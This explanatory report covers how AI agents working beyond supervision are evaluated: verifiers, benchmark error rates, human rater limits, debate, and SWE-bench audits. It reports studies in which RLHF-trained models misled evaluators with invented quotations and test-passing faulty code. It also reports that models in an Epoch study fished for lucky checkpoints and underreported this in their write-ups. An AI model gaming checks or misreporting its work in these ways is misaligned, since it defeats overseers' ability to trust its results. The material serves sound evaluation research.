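# Evaluating AI systems that act beyond direct human supervision: verifiers, benchmarks and monitoring

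## What unsupervised action is and what an evaluation consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with tools, such as running code, browsing the web, editing files and sending messages. These actions take effect as the agent makes them, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing until a person reads it and acts on it. An agent's run can also continue for hours after the person who started it has turned to other things. The parts of the run that no person checks are unsupervised.

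Evaluating an agent means gathering evidence about how it will behave, so that someone can decide whether to rely on it. Nobody can read every run of a system that works all night, so evaluators depend on verifiers. A verifier is a procedure that takes a task and an agent's run or output and returns a verdict or score without a person deciding each case. Developers use verifiers to score benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems, and firms use similar checks to monitor agents already in service. A flaw in the verifier therefore affects both benchmark results and monitoring.

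### Degrees of supervision

In the closest form of supervision, the agent proposes each step and waits for a person to approve it. Under looser supervision, the agent proceeds while the person watches and interrupts if something looks wrong. The person may also review only the finished result, as when a programmer reviews a code change before merging it. If there are many results, the person may read only a sample. In the least supervised case, nobody reviews the agent's work.

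When an agent is checked matters as much as how much it is checked. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that as step-by-step supervision recedes, checking shifts to the permissions that limit what an agent may touch, the logs of what it did, the checkpoints at which a run can stop and the validators that judge the outcome. They point out that a checkpoint after a payment comes too late. Reviewing the result is therefore a real safeguard for a code change that hasn't been merged, but a weak one for a payment that has already gone through. Shi and DiFranzo also reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agent systems. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's tools, 6 clearly described where a checkpoint sat and 4 clearly described an independent validator. One person did the coding, from public material only, so the counts show what developers disclose, which may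 be less than what they build.

Most measurements of supervision in practice concern coding agents, and the companies that sell those agents did much of the measuring. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops, whether it has finished, has a question or the user has interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) found a similar pattern in data from companies using Claude Code, with a median of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for at most 30% of the time. Some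 of the time in long turns is idle, as in one run that went past three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build to finish.

How long an agent runs is a poor guide to its ability, because it may take ten minutes to do something that would take a person a day. OpenAI instead sorts its internal research tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that the company estimated its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

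Users' habits have moved in the same direction. In Anthropic's February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems.

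Newer figures cast doubt on how carefully users check what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were fine, so Anthropic inserted one plainly dangerous command into the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% of them caught it. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change, but the result is evidence against assuming that a person who clicks "approve" has usually checked the command.

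Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default run in a mode where a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, replaces the person in deciding on each step. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. It also describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and left three code changes to review in the morning. This is a vendor's customer story, but it is a clear case of supervision by result. Other users run several agents at once, so they cannot watch any of them closely. At Cursor, the maker of a code editor with built-in agents, 86.6% of the most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of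 those between the median and the 90th percentile.

Outside coding, the evidence is thinner. Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, about half of them for software engineering. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds.

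### An invented invoice agent

Suppose a firm has an agent that handles supplier invoices overnight. It reads emailed invoices, matches each one to a purchase order, updates the ledger and pays the supplier. It makes 10,000 payments a month. Nobody watches it work, and the accounts clerk has time to look at perhaps a hundred payments afterwards. The firm, the agent and the numbers are invented.

"Success" can be defined more or less strictly here. On the weakest definition, the agent succeeds if it finishes and reports that it has paid everything, but that report may be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The firm might therefore require that the payment appear at the bank and that the ledger match. An agent could meet that requirement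 and still pay the wrong supplier, or pay the same invoice twice. A stricter definition requires the agent to pay the right amount to the right account, once, for goods that the firm ordered and received.

Even then, the firm might care whether the agent stayed under its spending limit, asked a person when company policy required it, or emailed one supplier's bank details to another. If a fraudster sends a copy of a genuine invoice with a new account number, the agent should leave it unpaid and report it. Counting completed payments would reward the agent for falling for the fraud, but if the firm counted only wrong payments, an agent that never paid anyone would have a perfect record.

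### The parts of an evaluation

Each of these readings leads to a different test, so an evaluation needs to start from a specific claim. An evaluator who starts from "the agent can pay routine invoices under €5,000 without review" knows which invoices to collect and what would count against the claim, whereas "the agent is good at invoices" is too vague to test.

A task turns the claim into one concrete job with defined inputs, such as a particular invoice, order book and payment policy, and defined criteria for success. Anthropic suggests that two domain experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an agent has passed. If two accountants would disagree about whether to pay an invoice, the agent's result will depend partly on which of them wrote the answer key.

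The environment is everything the agent can see and change during the test. For the invoice agent, that would be copies of the mailbox and ledger, and a dummy bank. The environment limits what the test can reveal. If the dummy bank accepts every payment, the firm learns nothing about what the agent does when a real bank rejects one, such as whether it waits or tries again and pays twice.

The evaluation harness is the software that runs the agent on each task, records what it does and passes the result to the verifier. It also has to reset the environment between runs so that payments from one run are not still in the ledger when the next begins. Anthropic distinguishes it from the agent harness, the software around a model that lets it call tools and act. A test result applies to the model and its agent harness together, so a firm that replaces either one has a different agent.

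Each run generates a trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, reasoned, did and produced. Two runs can end with the same correct payment even if the agent overrode a fraud hold in one of them, and only the trajectory will show the override.

The verifier turns the run into a verdict. It may be a programmatic check, which is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input, such as a script that compares the ledger with the bank's records. It may also be a model judge, an AI model that reads the run or output and scores it. Model judges suit qualities such as the tone and accuracy of an email to a supplier. Either kind of verifier can mark a good run as a failure. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, one of Anthropic's models found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that got the user a better result, and the benchmark scored this as a failure.

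A score summarises many verdicts, and the choice of summary matters because agents behave differently from one run to the next. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The 98% figure suits a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts. A firm paying thousands of invoices gets only one attempt at each, so even at 99.9% accuracy the invoice agent would make ten wrong payments a month.

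The last part of an evaluation is the decision it informs. NVIDIA's *Evaluation*, a page of guidance for developers, describes the purpose of evaluation as guiding improvement, and a rough score may be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of an agent. The same score may be far too weak for the invoice firm, which has to decide whether to let the agent pay unattended, perhaps only below some amount, or to keep the clerk approving payments.

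### When the verifier is wrong

Evaluators measure how often a verifier errs by comparing its verdicts with ground truth, the verdicts they treat as correct, which are usually careful labels by experts. For example, accountants might label 100 test runs of the invoice agent, one invoice per run, and the firm would compare their labels with the verifier's verdicts.

| | Accountants: success | Accountants: failure | Total |
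|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier: pass | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Verifier: fail | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier passes, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it fails, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The verifier reports a success rate of 82%, close to the true rate of 80%, only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the score. Some authors use the terms the other way round. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses "false positive" for good work that the verifier rejects, because it treats an unmet requirement as the thing to detect.

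It is easy to use the wrong denominator when calculating error rates. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, experts re-read failed runs and concluded that 9 of 168 runs, or 5% of all runs, had been wrongly marked as failures. The false negative rate must be higher if any of the 168 were real failures, because its denominator includes only runs that should have passed. Reviewing only failed runs also cannot reveal runs that passed when they shouldn't have.

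Verifier and accountants agree on 90 of the 100 invoices. That number flatters the verifier too, since a verifier that passed everything without looking would agree with them on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The verifier passes 82% of runs and the accountants pass 80%, so by chance both would pass a run 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6% of the time and both would fail it 0.18 × 0.20 = 3.6% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 69.2%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The verifier that passes everything would get 0. Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely in real data. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), human judges and automatic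 verifiers agreed on 84.0% of 400 runs, with a kappa of 0.640, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement.

An evaluation can mislead even when its verifier matches the ground truth. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability or behaviour it is claimed to measure. For example, a test of clean, typed invoices gives little evidence of how an agent will handle blurred scans and fraud. Task validity holds when a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds when a passing verdict means that the agent did the task.

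### What a wrong verdict costs when nobody looks

When a person reads each result, they can correct a wrong verdict. Otherwise, the error enters the benchmark score, where a false positive makes a poor agent look better and a false negative makes a good one look worse. It can also enter training. Developers often train agents by rewarding the runs that a verifier passes, so a false positive teaches the agent to repeat the failure, while a false negative withholds credit from good work and may slow learning. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* gives this reasoning but does not measure either effect.

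Some firms already leave part of the decision to deploy to the verifier. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, describes an August survey in which 56% of respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents said that they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated evaluation alone, or were preparing to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, though two waves of a trade survey are weak evidence of a trend.

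Suppose the invoice firm did the same and used its verifier as the only check on 10,000 proposed payments a month. If live invoices resembled the test set, the verifier would hold back 1,800 payments, 400 of them correct. The firm would soon learn about those 400 because unpaid suppliers would call. The other 8,200 payments would go out, about 600 of them wrong. The firm would be less likely to hear about errors such as double payments, because the suppliers would have less reason to report them.

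## Deciding what people can still judge

Ground truth usually comes from people. In the invented invoice example, the accountants could label 100 runs because they could compare each payment with an order and a delivery note. Much of what agents produce is longer, more specialised or more persuasive than an invoice. When people misjudge it, their mistakes carry over to any verifier that relies on their labels. An evaluator therefore needs to know which parts of a task people can judge before automating the rest.

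### How preferences become scores

Developers often ask people which of two outputs is better instead of asking for scores, because raters can compare two emails without agreeing on what seven out of ten means. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects many of these choices, trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses the same kind of data to evaluate models. It shows users answers from two models, asks which is better, and ranks the models by the results.

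The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns choices into scores. Each output gets a score s, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

When two scores are equal, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose either one. Suppose the invented invoice agent drafts two emails to a supplier about a rejected invoice, and 73 of 100 raters choose email A over email B. The formula matches that split if A's score is about 1 higher than B's, because ln(73/27) ≈ 1. If B's score is also about 1 higher than that of a third email, C, then A's score is about 2 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that about 88% of raters would choose A over C, even though nobody has compared them.

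The scores measure how often raters choose an output, whatever their reasons. If most raters choose email A because it is friendlier, it gets the higher score even if it gives the wrong payment date. A 73–27 split could mean that 27 raters made a mistake, that 73 did, or that the raters wanted different things from the email.

### Why raters get it wrong

Some raters don't know enough about the task. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues recruited 475 crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The raters could search the web, and the researchers compared their answers with careful labels for 1,918 sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and 82.7% of the time in a later round, when the pool had had more practice. Inexperience therefore probably explains some of the earlier errors.

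The effect of too little time is harder to isolate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was right, with a model's argument for one of them. The stories ran to several thousand words. Even with the models the researchers started from, evaluators were wrong on 41% to 43% of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The reference answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. But the researchers did not give their own evaluators more time, so the study can't show how many of the errors the time limit caused. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), still lists whether extra time helps as an open question.

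Skilled raters still disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of all decisions because both rejected most papers. If an evaluator treats one expert's verdict on work like this as ground truth, the result depends partly on which expert was available.

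### Models that become more convincing

A rater may also approve an output because it is well presented. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes this worse. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about stories and one to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human raters. They asked 35 evaluators to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from the trained models.

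Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, though correctness barely changed. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model became better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented quotations. In programming, it wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

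Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The model being trained received stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When the critics supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

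The re-run covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, since real raters can't check long documents either. The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence about RLHF when the reward model has the information it needs, but it illustrates what can happen when that information is missing. An evaluator who scores an agent's overnight work from the agent's summary similarly lacks information about the work.

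In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) describes a related effect in training that used no approval signal. As a model was trained to solve school maths problems correctly, people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling its correct solutions from its wrong ones. His team then tried to make solutions easier to check. They trained one model to write correct solutions that would convince a small verifier, another to write wrong solutions that would convince it, and the verifier to tell them apart. People's accuracy rose over the rounds of training, but the solver performed well below the level that ordinary training could reach.

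### When experts are the only test

Open-ended research often has no answer key, so someone who knows the subject has to read the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each one. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. One of the agent's papers got a 2 and the other a 1.

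The agents did all the engineering without help, but they abandoned promising ideas after small tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. A reader needs some knowledge of the problem to see how much the agent left out. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already settled on their own approaches and were coauthors of the study, so they may have been harsher than outside reviewers. A repeat of one project with a different model and agent harness produced nearly all the same failures.

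The agents' built-in AI reviewer also never accepted a draft. This doesn't show that it can tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Expert reading can matter even when a task has a score. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. After the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded gains outside the task, the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

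Both models had repeated near-identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. Fable 5 wrote in the transcript that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also spent a lot of space on mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods behind them. Most of the individual statements were true, but a judge who saw only the final output could easily have credited both models with a real invention. People had to read the transcripts to find out otherwise.

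More capable models have not removed the need for this kind of judgement. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the verdict on whether the models could automate the organisation as "not yet". A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

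### Critiques and debate

Most proposals for helping raters assume that judging work is easier than doing it. A programmer might need an hour to find a bug but only a minute to confirm one that somebody else has found. With AI-written critiques, a model reads the output and lists possible flaws, ideally with the passage that shows each one. The rater checks each possible flaw and then judges the output as a whole.

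Leike's team trained such a critic on code into which people had inserted bugs. It missed fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, but when people used it to decide whether programs were correct, their accuracy rose too little to rule out chance. Critics have improved since then. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating the correctness, significance and evidence of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure, an AI reviewer running GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. It made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but its correct ones were more often important and well supported. The study measured only the quality of the criticisms, and good criticisms don't guarantee a good decision.

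One reason is that AI critics have trouble telling large problems from small ones. Kim and colleagues found that AI critics inflated minor issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but complained about poor prioritisation. In the Kirgis study, the AI reviewer found many of the flaws that human experts considered fatal, but listed them among lesser complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. At the invented invoice firm, a critique that lists one duplicate payment among thirty remarks about formatting might not help a hurried clerk much.

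In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers, each can attack what the other has said, and the rater picks a winner. This is meant to make a false answer harder to defend, because an opponent is looking for the flaw. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate in which each side had three short turns, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy did not improve.

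This is the best recent evidence for debate with human judges, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy started low partly because the study was designed so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that change, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Weighted votes among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

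Earlier experiments help explain the inconsistency. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but otherwise did not consistently beat a judge working alone. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI analyses of a sentence, the raters' accuracy did not improve. AISI's agenda also describes human trials in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or burying a flaw in a long argument.

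*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a variant of debate for labelling training data. The second model criticises the first model's answer without having to defend a false one, which is an artificial requirement of the usual set-up. The paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, though success rates fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

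### Splitting the task and assisting the rater

If a task is too large to judge whole, an evaluator can split it into claims that a person can check one at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows when this gives a guarantee. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out, and the user has to supply both rates. If they are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and four independent checks at most about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But if all four checks rely on the same forged delivery note, they may fail together, and the false claim's chance of surviving could stay near 30%.

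In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) see this dependence as a central weakness of current methods for splitting up hard research questions. They also point out that some of the pieces will still need judgement. A person can check whether an experiment ran as described, but deciding how much it bears on the main question may be nearly as hard as answering that question. Splitting is worth doing if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody has established how often that is true for open-ended research.

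Rater assistance can also mean sending people only the cases where they are likely to improve on the AI's verdict. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, an AI rater judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched. The system kept the AI's verdict when confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The combined system scored 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

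The researchers then tried nine kinds of help for the human raters. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence. Once the raters had more practice, however, the evidence made no measurable difference, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

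All these remedies are weaker if the person and the assistant make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is likely because models learn from human approval. The errors that remain after training therefore tend to be ones that people miss, and an assistant with similar training may miss them too. Their argument is about future AI research and they did not test it with an experiment, but some of the evidence is consistent with it. Kim and colleagues found a 21% overlap between the issues that two AI reviewers raised about the same paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would.

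Sharing an AI assistant might also make people's judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people who had read the same AI critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original human reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish much, but if the critique did make them more similar, they are not four independent opinions.

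In Jain and colleagues' study, people beat the AI on the sentences where it was unsure, so people and the AI do not make all the same errors. The danger is greater where the AI was confident. No person reviewed 1,638 of the sentences in the combined system, and the published accuracies imply that about 125 of the AI's verdicts on them were wrong.

### Sorting the requirements of a task

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree and can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and then experts may agree with each other and all be mistaken. An evaluator therefore needs to test raters against known answers as well as against each other. One way to do that for a single task is as follows:

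1. Split the definition of success into requirements that can fail separately.
2. For each requirement, write down what evidence would settle it, and check that the rater will see that evidence. If it is only in the trajectory, a summary won't do.
3. Ask two experts to judge the same cases separately, without a time limit. If they disagree, rewrite the requirement and try again.
4. Give the people who will do the job the time they will really have, and mix in cases with planted flaws. Leike suggests deliberate tampering as a way to create test cases without knowing how good the original work was, but warns that it is hard to make the flaws realistic.
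5. If the raters miss too many, add help and repeat the test, including cases where the help is wrong. Keep it only if they catch more flaws overall and do no worse on those cases.
6. If they still miss too many, treat the requirement as one that people cannot judge.

For the invented invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Requirement | Can the clerk judge it? | What the judgement needs |
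|---|---|---|
| The email to the supplier is clear and polite | Directly | The email |
| The amount matches the order | Directly | The invoice and the order side by side |
| The firm has not already paid this invoice | With help | A search that displays similar earlier payments |
| A new account number is genuine | With help | The payment history and a call to a number already on file |
| The agent followed company policy all night | With help | An assistant that points to the relevant steps in the trajectory |
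| The goods arrived, when an employee may have forged the delivery note | Not from the records | A stock count |
| The agent will resist a kind of fraud it has never met | No | Evidence that past runs do not contain |

The clerk's results on planted cases determine where a requirement goes in the table. Suppose the firm changes the account number on 20 test invoices, and the clerk catches 9 alone and 18 with the payment history on screen. Checking the account number then belongs under "with help". The firm should scatter these cases among many ordinary payments because, according to AISI's agenda, people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. It should also repeat the test from time to time, since help that is useful to a new clerk may hinder an experienced one.

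The clerk can judge some requirements directly but has time to check only about one payment in a hundred. The firm would do better to automate the easy comparison of amounts with orders and have the clerk check suspicious account numbers. More reviewers looking at the same records wouldn't help with the last two requirements. For those, the firm could have a second employee confirm deliveries and require approval before the agent pays any new account.

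## Writing checks in code: tests, state checks and proof checkers

Comparing an invoice with an order is easy for a person but tedious to do 10,000 times a month, so it suits a programmatic check. Such a check costs almost nothing to run, but it tests only the conditions somebody thought to write down. Programmatic checks differ mainly in what they inspect: a final answer, a program's behaviour, the state an agent leaves behind, a result recomputed from the agent's work, or a formal proof.

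### Matching an answer

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Suppose a test asks the invented invoice agent for the total due on an invoice, and the stored answer is 1200.00. An exact match fails "€1,200" and "1.200,00", the German way of writing the same amount. Strict matching therefore tends to fail correct answers. Loosening the match lets wrong answers pass, since a check that searches the reply for "1200" will also accept "the total is not 1200".

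Matching also doesn't check how the agent reached its answer. An agent that copies the printed total without adding up the lines is right whenever the supplier's arithmetic is right, so a test made up only of correct invoices can't distinguish it from an agent that does the sum.

### Unit tests and the SWE-bench Verified audit

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Two very different programs can both pass, because the test checks only the result. Passing doesn't show that the code works on untested inputs.

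SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, grades coding agents this way. Each task comes from a resolved issue, usually a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). Hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the issue and whether what worked before still works. The projects' developers wrote these tests for their own fix, known as the gold patch, and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

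OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that the company kept became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

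The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow: they required implementation details that the issue did not specify. One such task is to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests run.

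In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests were too broad because they checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. One task describes a single bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers had fixed three bugs at once, and their tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model had trouble with. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which would be 16.4% of the benchmark if the other 362 tasks were all sound. That is still well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. This selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed them.

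The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not specify, and in its reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend 15 turns per task questioning versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

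Contamination makes the problem with narrow tests worse, because a model that has memorized the fix can reproduce a function name that it would otherwise have to guess from the issue. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

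### Wrong patches that pass

To find tests in SWE-bench Verified that were too lenient, Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) used AI models to write stronger ones, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. They then regraded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The 19.8% is a share of the patches that passed the original tests, not of all incorrect patches, so it is not a false positive rate.

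In one task, the code has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text, though they would fail on one stored as a number. But the issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an engineer could object that the new test is too broad. Someone has to decide what the issue implied before judging whether the patch or the test is at fault.

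Other requirements are very hard to write as tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. About half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others were badly written. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to reviewers' comments as a human developer would, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they could do.

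METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This result is in some tension with OpenAI's audit, but the sample was small and came from three of the 12 projects.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, but they come from project histories in much the same way. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on each, which identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

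OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither count includes flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that covered too little of the requested feature. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

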